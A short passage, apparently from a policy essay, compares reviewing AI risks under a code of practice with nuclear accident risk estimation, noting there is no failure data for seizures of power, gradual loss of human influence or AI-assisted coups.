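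Changing course should be easier for AI developers, who release new models every few months, than for the owners of reactors built to last 40 years. But Rasmussen's team could use failure records for valves and pipes to estimate which nuclear accidents were most likely, and reviewers of the Code will have no comparable data on seizures of power or the gradual loss of human influence. Regulators could also still change their rules after Three Mile Island, but they might not be able to after a successful AI-assisted coup.
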